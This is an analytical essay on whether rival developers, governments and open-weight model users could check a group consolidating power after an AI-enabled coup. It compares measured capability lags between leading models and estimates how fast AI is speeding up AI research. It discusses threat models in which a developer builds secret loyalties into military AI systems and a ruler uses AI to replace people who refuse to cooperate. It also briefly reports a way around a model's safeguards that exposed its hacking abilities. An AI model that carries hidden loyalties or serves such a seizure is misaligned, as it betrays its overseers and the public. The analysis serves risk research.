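# Rival holders of frontier AI as a check on consolidation after a seizure of power

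## What a seizure of power leaves undone, and who could contest it

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. A handful of companies build them, businesses and governments pay to use them, and anyone with enough hardware can download models somewhat behind the best. Some researchers worry that a small group, or even one person, could use such systems to take control of a country. If that happened while others still held AI that was nearly as good, could those others stop the group from making its control complete, and would they?

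A *seizure* is the act by which a group takes control of a government or something comparably powerful. *Consolidation* is the period afterwards, when the group removes or absorbs those who could still reverse the seizure. *Entrenchment* is reached when nobody who remains can dislodge the group.

In Ghana, for example, the military seized power but failed to consolidate it. Discontent with its rule spread through much of society, and the junta ended up handing the country back to a more democratic government. Tom Davidson, who studies AI and power grabs at the research institute Forethought, describes the case in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

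Troops can occupy a capital's ministries and radio station in a day, but getting everyone else to obey takes longer. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014), which treats a military coup as an attempt to create a shared expectation that the coup has already won. Soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so the plotters broadcast a credible claim of victory and hope nobody contradicts it. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army might be enough, provided the rest don't know what their colleagues think. But that expectation can later reverse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* describes similar uncertainty among foreign policymakers, who often can't tell who is exercising power or whether the seizure will succeed. It counts more than 490 failed and successful coups since 1950.

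Whoever seizes power must also run the country. Ghana's junta needed the rest of society to cooperate, and its soldiers belonged to that society. Davidson worries that sufficiently powerful AI would remove this dependence, because a ruler could use it to replace people who refuse to cooperate. If he is right, strikes and quiet non-cooperation would become much less effective, and the people best placed to reverse a seizure would be those with comparable AI.

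Seizing power and consolidating it can be more or less the same process. In Venezuela, Davidson's main example of an "executive coup", a head of state eroded the checks on the office over many years, and nobody can name the day on which the seizure happened.

### Who else holds the technology

A *rival holder* is a developer, government or user outside the seizing group whose AI comes close to the best available. How much a rival can do with its AI depends partly on how it gets its models. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the file and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can refuse any customer. An *open-weight* model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, and its publisher cannot recall the copies. Either way, someone has to supply the *compute*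 for training and everyday use, meaning specialised chips and the electricity to run them.

| | Developers | Governments | Users of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Their own, including unreleased ones | Mostly rented from developers; some fund their own | Downloaded copies |
| Compute | Large fleets, owned or rented | Some of their own, plus authority over data centres on their soil | Whatever they own or can rent |
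| Money | Revenue and investors | Taxes and borrowing | Anything from a hobbyist's budget to a large firm's |
| Armed force | None | Armies, police, intelligence services | None |
| Legal standing | Companies under some state's law | Make law, sign treaties, recognise other governments or refuse to | No common standing |

Many organisations use frontier AI but don't hold any themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the language-model use that businesses buy through APIs, the channels for sending requests to a developer's model. A bank or ministry that gets its AI this way can use it only as far as the supplier allows. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a proposal for balancing power among institutions, recommends competing open-source, public and private AI, along with public infrastructure, so that states and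 citizens don't depend entirely on companies. Some of its other remedies, such as oversight bodies with subpoena power, depend on a working legal order, which might not survive a seizure of power.

Among the rivals who could contest a seizure of power, only governments have armies. This makes them the best armed, but it also means their resistance could start a war. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that states might take military action to pre-empt a rival whose AI was about to give it a massive technological advantage.

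### The rivals depend on who seizes power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. Hadshar notes in *New 80k problem profile* that some people who worry about such plots mainly fear the head of an AI company, while others mainly fear a head of state. Who is left to resist depends a good deal on which of them seizes power.

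The head of an AI company has the best access to the models by default, but no army and no legal claim to rule. According to Davidson, such a person would probably try to seize power by putting secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve one person, into AI that the military later deploys. The plan would fail if someone discovered these loyalties five years later. The government, with its police and troops, and every other AI developer could oppose the attempt. Davidson grants that if another company's AI controlled half the military, it would be much less clear that the coup could work.

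Unlike the head of an AI company, a head of state starts with the army, the law and a plausible claim to legitimacy, and can carry out most of a power grab openly. Domestic developers are subject to the state's authority, so companies that would compete with a rogue chief executive at another developer may end up supplying a head of state who seizes power. Davidson told AXRP that developers could be in quite a weak bargaining position if the executive branch demanded AI without guardrails. Even an excellent model would not help a developer much against state-owned robots, because the government decides what software they run.

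The main remaining rivals are foreign states, the developers under their protection, and whoever is running open-weight models beyond the regime's reach. Domestic legislatures and courts keep their formal powers, and Hadshar, in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, wanted them to have access to frontier AI, as the executive does. But an opposition that rents its AI from a company the president controls would be a weak check.

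Senior officers fall somewhere in between. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. But an officer who takes the capital has neither the developer's models nor the president's legal authority, and may face opposition from both the developer and the president.

### One country is not the world

A group that seizes a country, even the one with the best AI, still doesn't control most of the world. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar acknowledges that the path from seizing one institution to making all the important decisions about the future could be long. No single institution makes those decisions now. By Hadshar's figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%.

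A lead big enough to cover that distance is called a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a position strong enough to achieve complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who expect such an advantage think it will come about. They expect AI to take over AI research and widen the leader's lead, which the leader then uses to develop new weapons and stop every other AI programme by threat or attack. Other experts doubt the whole sequence and expect AI to replace a lot of human work without ever producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others.

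A coup needs a much smaller lead. Forethought does connect the two contests, arguing that a successful coup in the country at the frontier (the United States at the time of writing, possibly China later) could ultimately let its leaders take effective control of the rest of the world. Davidson gives an economic version of this argument. While power in the United States is spread out, American companies compete to sell AI abroad, which holds prices down. A dictator could make them all charge an extortionate rate, and foreigners would pay it because they would have no other source.

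The last step fails if a foreign developer sells something nearly as good. Foreign rivals are therefore most clearly useful against world dominance, and they may do much less for the people inside the captured country. A foreign government could keep itself out of a dictator's reach and go on trading with the regime indefinitely. Still, that government's survival matters to those people too because, as 80,000 Hours observes, a regime that had become the sole global hegemon would face no external threats.

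### Why exclusive access matters

The argument for counting rivals as a check comes largely from *AI-Enabled Coups*. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give three reasons why advanced AI would make coups more likely. A ruler could staff the army and the civil service with AI loyal only to the ruler. A developer could build secret loyalties into AI systems. And a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. If everyone had those abilities, they write, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check.

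The authors expect access to frontier AI to narrow. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The authors think the number of frontier projects will probably shrink further, partly because of cost. The price of developing a frontier model was rising about 2.5-fold a year, and they cite a forecast that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. High upfront costs and a low cost of serving each extra customer are typical conditions for a natural monopoly.

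Another reason is that the first project to automate AI research might pull far ahead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after full automation, software improvements alone would deliver as much progress as three years at recent rates. A project with a four-month lead would then be three years of progress ahead, about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

Governments might also deliberately merge the projects. A US congressional commission had already called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, and the authors think such centralisation could create a lead of many years. Outsiders might not know how far behind they were, because developers use models internally for months before release, and in April 2025 no rule required them to disclose what those models could do.

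This case depends heavily on the 40% figure, which is one author's estimate from work that was then unpublished. The authors also list evidence against their case, which they judge weaker overall. Their data on the costliest models to train include four groups for 2000 to 2020 and more than twenty for the years since. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, came close to the frontier on relatively little compute. Thieves may copy the best models, and higher profits may draw in new entrants. The compute needed for a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year, so poorer groups could often match a frontier model one or two years later. This evidence makes a lasting monopoly look less natural than the cost figures alone suggest, but it doesn't show that followers can keep level with a leader, which a check on power would seem to need.

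Conversely, rivals with comparable AI should make a coup harder, and the report partly makes this point. Several projects of similar ability could deploy AI systems that monitor one another in high-stakes settings, whereas if a single project had a big lead, nobody outside it would have the expertise to audit it.

This inference has limits, however. The authors still see a serious risk when several companies have similarly capable AI. A president whose robot soldiers obey the president doesn't need more capable AI than anyone else. Their argument is also about *preventing* a seizure. Afterwards, the group has the powers of a state as well as its AI, so a rival strong enough to have deterred the attempt may be too weak to undo it.

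### What the check needs

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not by itself proof of permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Rival holders of frontier AI are one such means, and they could fail in four ways.

A rival's AI has to be close enough in capability to the group's to matter in a contest. Even a small gap may widen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that faster-than-exponential growth makes a lead proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same path. The rival also needs compute to run its AI. It has to get through the first weeks without the group *neutralising* it, which means leaving it unable to use its AI against the group, whether by force, law, purchase or cutting off supplies. And its leaders have to choose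 to act when waiting or striking a deal may look safer.

Meeting all four conditions is demanding for any single rival. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 70% chance of meeting each condition, given that it has met the ones before. Its chance of meeting all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. But the group has to deal with every rival. If there are four rivals and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one meets all four conditions is 1 − 0.76⁴, or about 67%, though one may not be enough.

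Assuming that rivals are independent is generous, because they may buy chips from the same supplier or answer to the same government. Each may also watch the others before deciding whether to resist, as soldiers do in Singh's account of a coup. If they all succeeded or failed together, the figure would drop back to 24%, however many there were.

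## How far apart the holders of frontier AI are

A rival whose AI is years out of date probably can't do much against a group that has just seized a government, but one only a few weeks behind might be nearly as troublesome as an equal. Researchers usually measure the gap as a *capability lag*, the time between the leader reaching some level of ability and the rival reaching it. For Chinese and open-weight models, the lags published in 2026 range from a little over one month to about ten. Part of that range reflects real differences in lag, and part comes from how researchers measure it.

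### Turning scores into months

Many of the figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, to place models on a single scale. Its statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners use the same set of answers to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty. For each benchmark, Epoch estimates the ability a model needs to score 50% and how steeply scores rise with ability. Each model then gets the ability score that best fits all its results. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch scores only models with at least four benchmark results.

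A rival's lag is the time since the leader first reached the rival's score. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. GPT-5 had reached 150 in August 2025, and the first model to pass 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the day it came out. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so without one it would have passed six months by the end of May.

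Epoch calculated the gap between the best open-weight and best closed models for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. On average, the open-weight models were four months, or 8 ECI points, behind. Those two figures look inconsistent, because by Epoch's own trend the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months.

Most of the difference comes from a lenient definition of catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and refits the index each time. An open model counts as catching up with an earlier leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of the resamples, even if its best-estimate score is lower. Suppose Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model from 11 December, in one resample out of ten. It would then count as matching the frontier as it stood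 until 5 February 2026, when the next leader came out, and its lag at release would fall from five months to two and a half. When Epoch requires the open model's best estimate to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rises from four months to six.

The remaining month or so probably arises because the frontier moves in steps. It stayed at about 150 from August to November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 gets credit for that whole period. A straight line between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro would have passed 151.6 in late September. Six months seems the fairer figure for judging rivals as a check on power, because a rival with a one-in-twenty chance of being as good as the leader is a weak check.

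All of these lags are backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes them from the forward-looking lag, which is how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current level. The forward-looking lag is arguably the one that matters after a seizure of power, because the group already has its best model and the rivals have to catch up with that model. But it is a forecast, and most published figures don't include it.

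### The leading American developers

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4 in February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

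Those are the times that individual models led, and a company can lead for longer by replacing its own model. In Epoch AI's list of successive leaders, four OpenAI models led in turn from 11 December 2025 until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took over on 9 June 2026, so one company led for six months. (In the scores Epoch published in May, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks between two of the OpenAI models.) Other companies stayed fairly close during that time. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, scored 155.1 on 8 April, a level the frontier had first passed two months earlier.

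Which company leads also depends on the field. Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee*, a page listing that researcher's findings, gives overall scores for September 2026: 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 was equivalent to less than two months of progress at the usual rate. Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

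People also rate these companies' models almost equally. On Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 22 points separated the highest and lowest scoring of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI in March 2026. The scale resembles chess ratings, and by the usual chess formula a 22-point gap means that voters would prefer the top company's answer to the fourth's about 53% of the time. According to the report, a high place may partly reflect tuning to the site, so this is weaker evidence than the ECI.

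If the head of one American AI company seized power, several other companies would have models a few weeks or perhaps two months behind its own, and better in some fields. If a president brought all the American developers under control, the closest remaining rivals would mostly be Chinese developers and people running open-weight models, and they are further behind.

### The United States and China

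Every model at the frontier of the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind over that period, with a range of four to fourteen months. It treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point. The fourteen-month figure dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. When Epoch made the comparison, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025.

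The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields and fitted a single ability score to the results, much as Epoch does. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, similar to GPT-5 from eight months earlier, while GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

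DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. In CAISI's results V4 is almost as good as GPT-5.5 at competition mathematics, and it got 90% on the science test GPQA Diamond, against 96%. It did far worse on three tests that DeepSeek's report had left out:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
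|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% |

CAISI's own notes point to some of the reasons to doubt the figure of eight months. CAISI gives the five fields equal weight, but for DeepSeek V4 two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, rest on a single benchmark each. Those two benchmarks therefore carry 40% of the weight, and V4 did badly on both. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the challenges. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software, CAISI tends to get lower scores than other evaluators, probably because of its prompts, tools and limits on how much text a model may process. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, because CAISI hasn't published it. CAISI's statistical model allows questions to differ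 in difficulty but assumes that they all separate strong models from weak ones equally well.

CAISI is also part of a government that wants American AI to be ahead. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. Weighting the benchmarks differently would change the eight-month gap somewhat, but reducing it to DeepSeek's figure of two months would require largely disregarding the tests on which V4 did worst.

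Three months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That puts it six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. Part of the drop from eight months to six may come from a change in the tests, since the July results include no abstract-reasoning benchmark.

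On 16 July, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website), after earlier estimates had put China six to twelve months behind. Analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Other results were much weaker. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored about 39%, while some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder.

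CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3 together, but only on hacking. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives no lag in months. In one of the tests, ExploitBench, models try to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

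The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best finished six and seven times out of ten.

The assessment's overall hacking score for Kimi K3 rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which customers normally can't do. The comparison therefore doesn't represent what the public could get from each model, but it is quite a good guide to what a group in control of the developer could do. The leaders have since advanced. OpenAI reported 100% on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it ran those tests itself and its setup may differ.

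scaling01 used the benchmarks available in July to calculate a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. That score falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, which puts Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. Trend lines fitted to each country's best models give a lag of 6.1 months. An index from the company Artificial Analysis gives only 1.2 to 1.6 months, but scaling01 trusts it less as a measure of general ability because 58% of its weight goes to tasks for AI agents and short coding problems. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that "the months are denser now" and thought the model was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six.

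The projected lag is longer. scaling01 puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, launched on 7 April 2026, at an ECI of about 161. The trend line for Chinese models reaches that score in March 2027, eleven months after the launch. Extrapolating from only the fastest-improving Chinese companies shortens the lag to a little under nine months. These forecasts depend on a handful of recent releases, but they suggest that a rival who looks five months behind could need twice that long to match the leader's best model.

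More recent reports differ on whether China is closing the gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published on 9 October by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". On 27 November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs.

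Percentages like China Daily's are hard to interpret. Stanford HAI put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026 and 0.4% in February 2025, so 3% isn't a record low in Stanford's series. Stanford calculates its percentages from Arena ratings, which have an arbitrary zero. Adding a thousand points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing the result of any vote. The 2.7% gap was 39 points, which means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, but it doesn't show how many months China would need to catch up.

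### Open and closed models

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is roughly the gap between Chinese and American ones. Yet Epoch's estimate that open models are four months behind is much shorter than most estimates for China. In October 2025, Epoch had found a gap of about three months for the period since January 2023.

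UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the most detailed work on hacking, puts the lag at four to seven months. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some solvable by a technically minded beginner and others requiring an expert. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a frontier model for hacking when it came out.

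The lag had narrowed from the six to ten months the institute measured in 2025. The institute cautions that open models may not repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure from a separate hacking index. On 16 October 2026 the best open model on that index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The same page reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

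Measured lags are longest on private benchmarks, whose questions the testers don't publish. In spring 2026, open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on those, compared with four to six on public ones.

| What was compared | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model, January–May 2026 | ECI, Epoch AI | 4, or 6 on best estimates |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks, CAISI | 8 |
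| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Four fields, CAISI | 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking, UK AISI | 4 on short tasks, 7 on long attacks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Estimated ECI, scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking index, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |
| Open models, spring 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether developers could see the tests. They can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or by letting its questions into the training data. Epoch AI suspects that open-model developers do this more than closed ones, and gives this as one reason its four-month estimate may be too short. Private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. The gap may therefore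 be somewhat under ten months, but the private results are more relevant here because a rival resisting a seizure of power would face problems that nobody had published in advance.

A model can solve many short hacking problems and still fail partway through a 32-step attack. UK AISI treats its long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going. The cause may not matter much in a contest between a regime and its rivals. A real campaign against a defended network would probably be longer than "The Last Ones", which has no defenders.

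Researchers also choose different days and different models. UK AISI compares the release date of a strong open model with that of the closed model it matches, so it measures the gap when the open side has just caught up to that level. Epoch's average also includes the weeks when closed models have improved and no better open model has been released. That should make Epoch's figure longer, so it is probably as short as four months largely because Epoch uses a lenient rule for catching up.

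### Models that outsiders can't test

A group that seized power would use its best models whether or not it had released them. Forethought warned in 2025 that developers use models internally for months before release, and there was a well-documented example the following year. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. The first public model with about the same ECI score was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had come close in April. Anthropic's staff may therefore have had AI of that standard up to three and a half months before the public, though the February version may have been weaker than the one launched later.

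Adding Mythos Preview to the data doesn't change the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3, because the lag depends only on when the leader passed Kimi K3's level, and Kimi K3 scores well below Mythos. A developer could therefore have an unreleased model of almost any ability without changing the published lag.

The published lag still understates the gap if the leader passed the rival's level internally before it did so publicly. Suppose American developers typically use a model for six weeks before launching it, as Anthropic did with Mythos, while Chinese developers release theirs immediately. Kimi K3's lag would then rise from 4.4–5.3 months to 5.8–6.7 months, and the forward-looking lag to Mythos would rise from eleven months to more than twelve.

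The US government also held models back in 2026. According to Fortune, it initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. It also put temporary export controls on Mythos and Fable after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed the hacking abilities of the underlying Mythos model. A head of state who had seized power could presumably use the same powers to reserve the best models for the regime.

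In July, scaling01 suspected that such legal uncertainty explained Kimi K3's apparent catch-up, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 but were holding them back. Both models were out by mid-September. GPT-6 scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164, around ten points above the estimate for Kimi K3. This fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the companies may not have finished the models by July.

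The comparison leaves out some unreleased systems, such as Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, dated 8 May 2026, which Epoch AI lists without an ECI score. Such omissions are Epoch's other reason for thinking that four months may understate the gap. Chinese developers could have unreleased models too, which would make the true gap smaller than it looks. scaling01 thinks that unreleased models widen the American lead on balance, because American developers test their models more thoroughly before release, and guesses that this could add another month.

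## Whether a lead of a few months grows or closes

Being four months behind matters more when AI is improving quickly. If the leader's capability grows *g*-fold a year, a lead of *L* months makes the leader g^(L/12) times as capable as its rival.

| Lead | g = 10 | g = 100 | g = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 8 months | 4.6 | 22 | 100 |

Capability here means effective compute, the compute used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Tenfold growth a year is an illustrative starting point. Doubling the pace fits two years of progress into one, which raises g, the yearly growth factor, from 10 to 100. Tripling it raises g to 1,000. In Davidson's much faster scenario, three years of progress happen in four months, so a four-month lead would mean having 1,000 times the effective compute.

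The ECI may give a better sense of a difference in capability than effective compute does, because ten times the effective compute doesn't make anyone ten times better at defending a network or winning over a general. On the ECI's earlier trend of 14 points a year, four months equaled nearly five points. At twice that pace, four months would equal more than nine points, a little less than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.

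The formula assumes that the rival stays L months behind. Faster progress widens the capability gap that each month of lead represents, but copying can shorten the lead.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff between August and October 2026. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, according to METR, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the latest year as in the previous two.

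The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR said a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it.

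Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison. Unreleased models strengthen the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos, with otherwise unchanged progress, could explain the public models alone. That explanation is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

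METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. It subjectively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, though other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so Anthropic's doubling comes on top of most of that earlier gain.

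Anthropic's staff feel a much larger speedup than twofold. In informal polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence, but the two figures may be compatible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how researchers might need to work ten times faster to double the pace of progress:

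- Effective compute depends on both training compute and methods. If growth in training compute hasn't sped up, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast.
- Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' time. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments is fixed, progress rises only with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
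- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the requirement to perhaps tenfold by now.

Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, calls the last figure very uncertain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a July note, METR (2026) separately calculated that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, this increase would multiply total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and that AI helps only with coding.

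A rival might not know how quickly the leader was moving. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic called a higher figure plausible in the private version of the same document, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A group that had just seized a government probably wouldn't invite outsiders in, as Anthropic did.

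### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could widen its lead until it produced more than 99% of world output, without attacking anyone. He calls the piece speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene militarily.

Economies have recently grown more or less exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots able to take over both mental and physical work, would break this pattern. A country could spend its output on making more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth would get faster as the economy got bigger. He represents this with the equation

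Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. With k = 1 and two countries starting at 1 and 0.8, the equation gives:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Ratio under exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
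| 0.9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 | 1.25 |

The leader's output becomes infinite at t = 1, so the equation can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth. For one country to end up with nearly everything, output would eventually have to double every couple of years. Davidson thinks output could plausibly double in weeks, but he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

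In this example, the follower reaches every level of output exactly 0.25 units of time after the leader. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's rises only because output grows by a larger factor in each successive 0.25 units.

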